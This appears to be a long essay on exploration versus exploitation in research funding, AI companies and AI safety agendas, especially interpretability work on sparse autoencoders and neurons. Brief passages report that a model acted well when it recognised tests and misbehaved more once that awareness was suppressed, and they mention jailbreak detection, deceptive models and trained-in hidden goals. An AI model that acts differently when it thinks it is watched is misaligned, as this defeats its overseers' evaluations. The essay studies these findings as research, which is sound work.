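Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two funders of American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, reviews its grants after a short time, expects results that the scientist specified in advance, and is unforgiving of failure when a grant comes up for renewal.

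The time before a review can make a large difference to a risky project. Suppose an approach has a one in five chance of working in any given year. A scientist reviewed after one year has an 80% chance of having nothing to show. If the review comes after five years, that chance falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Azoulay and colleagues identified 73 scientists whom HHMI had begun to support between 1993 and 1995 and followed their work through 2006, according to a news article reprinted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). They found that these scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants. The HHMI scientists also changed the direction of their research in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of work.

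HHMI chooses people it expects to do well, so its scientists might have done better even without its funding. To address this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the HHMI group and compared how each group's work changed over time. This removes differences that show up in a scientist's record, but a selection committee may notice promise that the record doesn't show. An HHMI appointment also brings prestige, and the comparison can't separate the effect of prestige from the effect of tolerating failure. The study is still better evidence about incentives than a comparison of cautious scientists with bold ones, because it follows the same people before and after their funding changed.

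Ordinary grant panels may also discourage exploration before any work begins. Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which panels marked down novel proposals and favoured extensions of established work. A scientist might then find it easier to publish a novel result than to get funding to look for one.

### AI-generated research ideas

AI systems can now suggest more research projects in a day than a laboratory could carry out in years. Whether this leads to more exploration depends partly on how much the suggestions differ from one another and from existing work.

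Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new idea. They collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They measured how different two ideas were with a language model that assigns a distance of 0 to texts with the same meaning and larger distances to less similar ones.

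| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers themselves. Those in the other two rows are later papers that cite at least one starting paper. The AI ideas were closer together in all of the 12 broad fields except mathematics. Combining several models helped only a little, since the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570.

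About 90% of the AI ideas used a method that the starting papers didn't contain, but only 10.5% addressed a new question. The systems mostly proposed other ways to answer existing questions, despite instructions to be original.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers for a minor technical detail and cover an unrelated topic, which makes human research look more exploratory. The keyword measure is also a poor test of exploration, because an unusual idea would have little in common with what most people study a year later.

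A bigger problem is the choice of models. Four of the five were small, with at most 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced only 2,400 of the 232,800 attempts, and all five were well behind the best models available by the end of 2026. GPT-5.4's ideas were even more alike than those of the smaller models, so greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to more variety. But Tang and Yang's results don't show how broad the newest systems' ideas are.

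### Broader scientists and a narrower science

Scientists who use AI seem to be choosing to work in a wider range of fields. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in or near biomedicine. The average number of fields in which a scientist published each year rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, and the share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. Both increases were larger than the earlier trend predicted.

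Part of the rise may come from how Zheng and colleagues chose their sample. They included only people with at least three papers in the database between 2023 and 2025, and people with several recent papers have had more chances to publish in several fields in those years. But the rise remained when they controlled for the number of papers.

It is less clear that AI was responsible. Scientists whose recent papers read as if AI had helped to write them had worked in more fields than other scientists before 2023, and the gap then widened. AI may have made it easier for adventurous scientists to explore, or it may just have appealed to them. The end of the pandemic and changes in funding could also have contributed.

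Science as a whole can become more concentrated even when each scientist works on more topics. For example, 100 scientists might each work on a different topic. If they all start spending half their time on the same new topic because AI is good at it, each will work on two topics instead of one, but half of all their research will be on a single topic.

James Evans, one of Foster's co-authors, reported a similar pattern with other colleagues in a 2026 study of 41 million papers. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article about caution in science, they found that researchers who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI favoured established fields over new ideas. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, however, papers became more evenly spread across topics after 2022.

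Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, also found little sign of it. They measured how much wording and technical terms overlapped across 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Variety hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Biomedical papers became more alike, but largely because journals had standardized their statements about licensing, data and authors' contributions. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline in variety disappeared.

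Computer science did become narrower as researchers moved to deep learning, a method that worked, but this started long before language models were in wide use. All the papers in this study date from before 2026, so it can't rule out a later effect of stronger models.

### Ideas are cheaper than tests

More ideas lead to more exploration only if somebody tests them. If AI speeds up reading and writing more than it speeds up experiments, untested hypotheses will pile up.

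If a biologist has 50 plausible hypotheses but time to test only five, and picks those most likely to give a publishable result, the extra ideas may add nothing to exploration.

Authors' statements of who did what on a paper give only a hint of whether testing is keeping up. Zheng and colleagues also examined these statements in 137,120 papers, nearly all from the PLOS journals. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, the share of papers that listed someone as checking results rose from 54.1% to 55.2%, but the share that listed someone as doing experiments or collecting data fell. The rise is small, and the statements don't show how many hypotheses went untested.

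Testing is less of a problem in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Extra ideas are therefore more useful there than in a field where every test takes months of laboratory work.

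## How AI companies divide effort between known methods and new ones

Testing an idea at an AI company usually takes a lot of computing power ("compute"), so how these companies use compute is one of the best public clues to how much they try out before settling on a model to release.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About 10% of this went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, training data, basic research and unreleased models.

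### How solid the compute figures are

The estimate starts from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, when spending for the last quarter of the year was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion for research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together.

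The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimated cost is about $130 million if every input is at its low end and $1.2 billion, or 24% of the $5 billion, if every input is at its high end. So the 10% is rough, but final runs almost certainly took less than half of the money.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these disclosures to make similar estimates:

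| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies behind the leaders can learn from them what works, so they should need fewer experiments. Of MiniMax and Z.ai, only MiniMax fits this expectation. The higher share of its spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on one video model, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, which is slightly too low because the total still includes spending on video experiments.

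These are also shares of money, not of calculation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because chips sit idle between runs and while people fix errors. If OpenAI's experiments got half as much calculation per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the calculation.

### Refinement outside the final run

Denain and Wu describe the work leading up to a final training run as exploration. Much of it wouldn't count as exploration in March's sense.

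A company that already knows how to build a certain kind of model will train small versions first. It compares mixtures of training data, adjusts settings, and uses the results to predict how well a large version will perform. The results arrive quickly, and the staff know roughly what to expect. Even if it takes a thousand experiments, this work refines a known method.

A final run can also be exploratory. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Its final run still counts as part of the 10%.

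Suppose a company spends $100 million: $10 million on a final training run, $50 million on tests of how its usual recipe scales, $25 million on producing more data by an established technique, and $15 million on designs nobody has made to work. An outsider would see that 90% of the money went to things other than the final run, but not that only 15% went to exploration. A second company with the same 90% could spend four times as much on unfamiliar designs.

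To compare how these companies divide their effort, we would need a list of experiments showing how much compute each one used, whether its method was already part of a released model, and what result the team predicted. The prediction would be especially useful because a team that can forecast a result closely is probably refining something it understands, while a team whose forecast ranges from failure to a large improvement is exploring. The team would have to write down its forecast before starting, because a successful gamble tends to look like a sensible next step afterwards. A company could publish the totals for each kind of work without revealing its methods.

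OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains the nearest thing to a list that separates exploration from exploitation, though the list has a different purpose. It sorts the work of OpenAI's AI agents into six phases defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. These phases don't separate exploration from exploitation, because code for an untried design and code for a slightly larger copy of last year's model both count as building.

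### A race for first place

March's argument about feedback implies that AI companies will drift toward what they already do well, but his second model, about competition, describes a pressure to try new methods.

In this model, each organization's performance is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution with some average and variability. One organization competes against N others that all have the same average and variability. If it matched them, it would have a 1/(N + 1) chance of coming first, so March looked for combinations of average and variability that gave it a better chance.

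Only the average result matters against a single rival, but variability also helps against several, and enough of it can make up for a lower average. As the number of rivals grows without limit, the average stops mattering. This is because an ordinary good result will usually beat one rival, but beating the best of many takes an exceptional result.

A simpler version with made-up scores illustrates this. Each of N rivals is equally likely to score anything between 0 and 10. A safe entrant always scores 6, while a bold entrant scores 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The safe entrant comes first only if every rival scores below 6, which has probability 0.6ᴺ, and last only if they all score above 6, which has probability 0.4ᴺ.

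| Number of rivals | Safe entrant comes first | Bold entrant comes first | Safe entrant comes last | Bold entrant comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 16% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% | 6% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 30% | 0.01% | 70% |

The bold entrant averages only 3, worse than the rivals' 5. Against three rivals, it still comes first more often than its equal share of 25%, but it also comes last most of the time. March noted that variability hurts an organization whose main aim is to avoid the bottom.

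Weaker organizations have the most to gain from gambling, because they're unlikely to win by performing normally. March argued that if they gamble, stronger ones have to gamble too, and they all end up competing for exceptional results. Suppose four companies all become bold entrants, each with a 30% chance of scoring 10. The chance that at least one of them scores 10 is 76% if they bet on different ideas, but only 30% if they all bet on the same one. Competition can therefore make each company take more risks without making the industry explore much more.

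### Second place and copying

In the model, only the winner earns anything, which isn't how AI companies make money. A company with the second-best AI model can still find customers, especially if it charges less. Against three rivals, the safe entrant in the example comes second 43% of the time, and the bold one never does. If second place is worth more than about a fifth of first place, the safe entrant earns more on average, even though it wins less often.

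Second place may become less valuable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that leading companies can run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research. If this widens their lead, a company in second place today could be far behind in two years, which would make gambling on new methods more attractive.

Copying further weakens the case for boldness, because a company may not keep a discovery to itself for long. Within months of o1's release, several other companies produced reasoning models, sometimes with several times less training compute. Companies can also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, which people in the field loosely call distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude.

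Even a company that immediately understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for a new training run to copy it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but probably not a tenfold one. A discovery therefore brings a temporary lead, which has some value but less than March's first prize.

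It's less clear that the weaker companies are the ones taking risks. Epoch AI suggests they might be, because a shortage of compute pushes a company to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. A leading company loses more when a risky idea fails, since its training runs are much larger. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less compute than OpenAI, used trial and error to develop influential techniques for saving memory and making training cheaper.

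Many of the most notable innovations came from companies with plenty of compute. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, the laws that describe how these models improve with size, and reasoning models. In March's model, an organization can raise its variability at will, but an AI company needs compute to find out whether an idea works at scale. The leading companies have the most compute, so they can try more risky ideas, even if they have less need to.

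### Google's merger

Until 2023 Google owned two large AI laboratories. Google Brain was part of its own research division, and DeepMind was a London company it had bought in 2014. On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it would merge them into Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress.

March, writing about such choices in general, expected several independent projects to do worse on average than a single coordinated one but to have a better chance of an exceptional result. By that reasoning, the merger should have made Google more reliable and somewhat less likely to produce something extraordinary. Because Google had only a few serious competitors, the higher average could easily have been worth the tradeoff.

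We can't test the prediction with one merger. Google did catch up with OpenAI, but Tworek, the former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to OpenAI's mistakes. A merged laboratory can also keep running several independent projects, so we can't tell from the organization chart how much variety Google lost.

### OpenAI's choices

OpenAI began narrowing its range of products in late 2025. In early December, a few weeks after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wanted them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-making app, as it turned its attention to coding tools and business customers.

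March noted that theories of how organizations set targets usually assume that people search more widely when results fall short. OpenAI instead responded to a threat by concentrating on its main product. However, these decisions were mostly about what to sell. A company can drop an app and still explore new ways to train models, or keep ten apps that all use the same method.

The evidence on research itself is mixed. Tworek had left to take more risks, but Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in February 2026 that long-term, foundational research still took up most of its compute and investment. Both could be true, since a laboratory may spend heavily on long-term research and still turn down a particular researcher's risky project. Chen's statement also doesn't show how much of that research departs from known methods, because a project can take years without doing so. The Decoder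 reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort, but the length of the effort doesn't show how uncertain the work was.

OpenAI's security problems in the summer of 2026 showed how quickly research effort can move. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. In the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI's September report.

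So researchers already had other uses for the chips. A limit on a company's most advanced model doesn't necessarily reduce the company's research and could free resources for neglected ideas. But it could equally lead to more refinement of older models, and the chip counts don't distinguish between the two.

Staff contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI also rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, people changing teams, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An incident can apparently change how a company divides its research effort within months, without anyone first working out the best division.

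### An age of research?

Ilya Sutskever, who had called scaling a low-risk investment, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He believed making existing systems a hundred times larger would improve but not transform them. He also complained that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing.

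Sutskever had a stake in this, because his company depends on a better approach existing. A year later, the established approach had not stalled. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on tasks with clear goals. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

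This counts against a strong version of Sutskever's claim, that companies would soon get little more out of the methods they had. Companies kept adding both new ideas and compute, so it doesn't count against the weaker claim that further progress needs both. METR thought that help from AI systems probably explained most of the acceleration at Anthropic, and that help isn't clearly either a new idea or more compute.

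The share of compute spent outside final training runs can't show whether AI companies have returned from scaling to research. OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute outside final runs in 2024, during what Sutskever called the age of scaling. A company that reported the same share for 2026 might have returned to research or might not have changed at all.

### Has exploration moved to new companies?

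Several prominent researchers have left large companies to try other approaches. Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to start a company working on world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long argued that language models wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind soon afterwards and founded a company whose systems are meant to learn from their own experience rather than mainly from human text. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end.

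This looks like exploration moving from large companies to new ones. A new company is in some ways an extreme form of the separate exploratory unit, since it has no established product to compete with for money and no parent company to supply compute.

Spreading new ideas across several companies might suit the industry. If five unrelated ideas each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 41%, whether one company pursues all five or five companies pursue one each. But if a single research director chooses what to fund, one mistaken belief can end all five projects. Five groups of investors are less likely to all make the same mistake, unless they follow the same fashion.

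New companies have a harder time testing ideas that need a lot of compute. Their investors may also lose patience before an idea has had a fair trial. If a new company succeeds, larger ones can copy it. Epoch AI notes that knowledge flows in both directions, and that large companies still follow academic research and the published work of smaller rivals. An investor who expects copying may hesitate to pay for the first trial, like the two groups that each wait for the other to test a new method.

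Departures are also poor evidence of how much exploration has moved from large companies to new ones. People who leave to pursue a risky idea tell journalists and investors about it, while those who stay and pursue one usually can't. OpenAI developed the first reasoning models internally, and the public learned of them only when they were nearly ready. Showing that exploration has moved would require several years of figures on exploratory spending at both large and new companies. The few estimates we have don't separate exploration from refinement.

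This pattern may not be new either. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. OpenAI then built its best-known products on it, getting much of the benefit of Google's exploration years before the recent departures.

### What research agents make cheaper

By September 2026, OpenAI had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Agents that do well-defined tasks might help exploitation first, because work with familiar methods comes with clearer instructions and its results are quicker to check.

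OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimated that agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

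Agents' performance also varied with the kind of work. EconoTimes reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This difference doesn't match a simple division between exploitation and exploration. Serving finished models to users is one of the clearest cases of exploitation at an AI company, and agents did poorly at it. They did better at monitoring training runs, which is useful for both routine upgrades and wild experiments.

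Agents seem to be weaker at choosing what to do. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' written output, but that measure exaggerates the gap, because a decision may take one sentence and the code to carry it out ten thousand lines. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment. They said that the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas, according to The Rundown AI.

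Academic scientists already ask AI for research ideas. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked ChatGPT to propose one, but those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves.

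Whether agents lead to more exploration depends on what they speed up. The group in the bandit example had a known method that yielded 5 units per period and a new one with a 0.3 chance of yielding 10. It needed three periods for a trial to pay off:

| What the agents change | Expected loss in the first period | Expected gain in each later period | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
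| The known method yields 8 instead of 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Both methods yield 60% more | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| A trial takes half a period | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 |

If AI agents improve only the known method, exploring becomes much less attractive, even though the new method is as good as before. This is a competency trap in which the improvement comes from software rather than from practice. If agents help equally with everything, the relative appeal of the two methods stays the same. If they shorten trials, the benefits of exploring arrive sooner.

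Some evidence suggests that trials are getting shorter. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, and some teams that used to help colleagues fix broken experiments got fewer requests. OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that time, so agents can't be the only cause.

Agents save labour, but a large training run needs the same chips whoever writes the code. OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink. The cost of exploring an idea will therefore fall more if researchers can test it on a small model than if they need a big one. But some innovations, including the Transformer, bring larger savings as training compute grows, so small tests can understate their value. A company that tests hundreds of ideas on small models and drops those that disappoint could reject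 one as important as the Transformer, even if it runs the tests well.

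## How AI safety organizations divide effort between established agendas and new ones

People who work on AI safety often have to choose a research agenda without knowing whether it would work when needed, because they are mostly trying to prevent failures that haven't happened yet. An AI company, by contrast, can check whether a new training method gives it a better model.

### Where the people and the papers are

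Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* surveys technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from causing large unintended harms. It estimates that the share of staff on safety teams at five large AI companies ranges from under 1% to under 5%.

Iterative alignment, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output, has the most people of any agenda. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it. It estimates 10 to 50 for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The *Shallow Review*'s website gives 2 to 20 for weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Most of the industry pays for iterative alignment, while unlearning relies on a few foundations, government institutes and companies. The review lists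 these funders without amounts, so funding is much harder to compare than staffing.

Published work is less concentrated than staff. The review lists roughly 770 papers and posts in 74 categories, including these:

| Category | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their flaws) | 57 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into readable features) | 44 |
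| Tests of what models can do | 34 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents) | 10 |
| Debate between AI systems | 6 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 |

The four largest categories contain 168 items, almost as many as the 37 smallest combined, but the number of papers is a poor measure of effort. The review lists 18 items on unlearning and 16 on adjusting models after their initial training. Such adjustment is the core of iterative alignment, which has at least ten times as many staff as unlearning. Many of those staff improve products and have no particular reason to publish.

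A small agenda isn't necessarily new. Agent foundations is older than today's language models. Emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad task can make it misbehave generally, was new in 2025 but already had 17 items. Someone who moved from iterative alignment to agent foundations would be exploring relative to their own past work but joining an existing tradition.

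Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* and admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". A commenter also reported that the entry on neglected approaches listed three papers under titles that didn't exist. Very early ideas are the hardest for reviewers to find, so the field probably explores somewhat more than the review suggests.

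### DeepMind tests a favourite method

The 44 items on sparse coding reflect several years of enthusiasm for one tool, the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents what it processes as long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognize, so that they could see which concepts a model was using, including ones that didn't appear in its output.

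Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but reported in March 2025 that it was cutting this work back. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explained that it was unclear how well sparse autoencoders worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features they find. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already be useful for something.

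The researchers chose the task of recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful. The training set had 4,046 examples, some of them disguised with "jailbreaks", wording designed to get around a model's safety training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

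The tool's competitor was a linear probe, one of the simplest methods available. It takes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. The team expected a detector that used only a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar examples, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The results went the other way:

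- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples.
- A detector that used a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
- A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of example but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on unfamiliar examples when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

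The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Before the test, the team removed these differences, which the linear probe might otherwise have learned. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the differences without the autoencoders.

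### Why one bad result was enough

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own experiment alone wouldn't have made them change direction, but that other groups had also been disappointed when they tried to use sparse autoencoders for detection, unlearning and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where they beat simpler methods.

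*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported one of these parallel results. The researchers' account of the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, says that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong alternative, and then the advantage disappeared. The researchers add that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more credible. However, it isn't fully independent of DeepMind's study, since two of the paper's five authors worked on both.

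Later evidence also supports this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on an artificial problem whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

DeepMind's team may still have moved away from the tool too early. Smith and colleagues conceded that it's extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They didn't abandon the tool entirely, and said they might return to it if somebody solved its main problems. Many other people kept testing it, so they could still discover if the team had made a mistake. The move looks more like a sensible reallocation by one team, in a field it considered over-invested, than like the hot stove effect.

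### A pragmatic programme

In December 2025 the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), which drew general advice from the team's experience and reported that it had stopped trying to reverse engineer neural networks completely. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda now thought its most ambitious version was probably dead.

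Under the new programme, researchers should choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward a real safety goal. They should try the simplest methods first and build new ones only if those fail. The team thought it had gone wrong in 2024 by judging autoencoders on how accurately they reproduced activations with few features. Those scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score would let them do.

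Nanda and colleagues gave the example of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better in this case than this simpler technique.

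The team recommends a time limit for curiosity-driven work. In its own work, it tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction shows promise. How well this works depends on how long good directions take to show promise. Suppose one direction in five is good and a team has 26 weeks. If good directions show promise within two weeks, trying 13 directions for two weeks each gives a 95% chance of finding at least one good one, while trying two for 13 weeks each gives a 36% chance. If good directions take ten weeks to show promise, the first plan finds none and the second still has a 36% chance.

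Nanda and colleagues called the choice "fundamentally a question of explore-exploit". They suggested longer time limits for slower kinds of research and said that a researcher could continue after two weeks if they consciously decided to. They also reported that team members disagreed about how much basic science to do.

### What the critics said

In a comment on the essay, one researcher objected that people can hardly ever predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said beforehand what their theories would be good for, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. The researcher thought much of the safety field had stopped aiming to solve the problem and was settling for small reductions in risk.

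Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that some people sincerely believe such work can substantially reduce the risk. A third pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a narrower objection. Understanding a model takes extra work, but the pragmatic programme compares the result with methods that don't try to understand the model. Projects then survive if they score well, whether or not they explain anything. This could happen even if everyone intends to pursue both aims, because scores are easier to compare than explanations.

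A proxy task can measure understanding. For example, Nanda et al. cite an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

Kuhn's views give some support to both sides. A commenter quoted him in favour of proxy tasks, since he thought paradigms win followers by solving problems that practitioners consider urgent. But Kuhn also thought that a new paradigm has few solutions at first and attracts people largely by its promise, so comparing it early with a mature method could eliminate something valuable. This argument is a weak defence of sparse autoencoders, because a large part of the field had already worked on them for years.

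### Anthropic and the return to neurons

Interpretability researchers first studied single neurons, the individual units of a network, but found that many responded to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Researchers then turned to tools that might separate these concepts again, including sparse autoencoders.

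In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. He had helped discover the circuit that first suggested superposition. When he retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its design, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open language model had one main job, when positive and negative activations were counted separately. In 2023, an automated study he had started at OpenAI had put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%.

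A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, also reconsidered neurons. It looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

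Shone and Dunlap's second report, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The detection result is another failure by the standard that DeepMind applied to sparse autoencoders, but neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training or labels.

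Understanding individual neurons may also not be enough to understand a whole model, because a person could still struggle to follow what many neurons do together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, presents neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) checked this in 23 open models by counting how many neurons each had to keep active for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because larger models have far more neurons.

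If Cammarata is right, the field's move away from neurons is a better example of the hot stove effect than DeepMind's move away from autoencoders. Researchers got poor early results on neurons using weak tools and odd models. Most of these researchers then moved to other work, and the field gathered little new evidence about neurons for years.

### Anthropic's shorter horizon

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities that was separate from Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing how models think.

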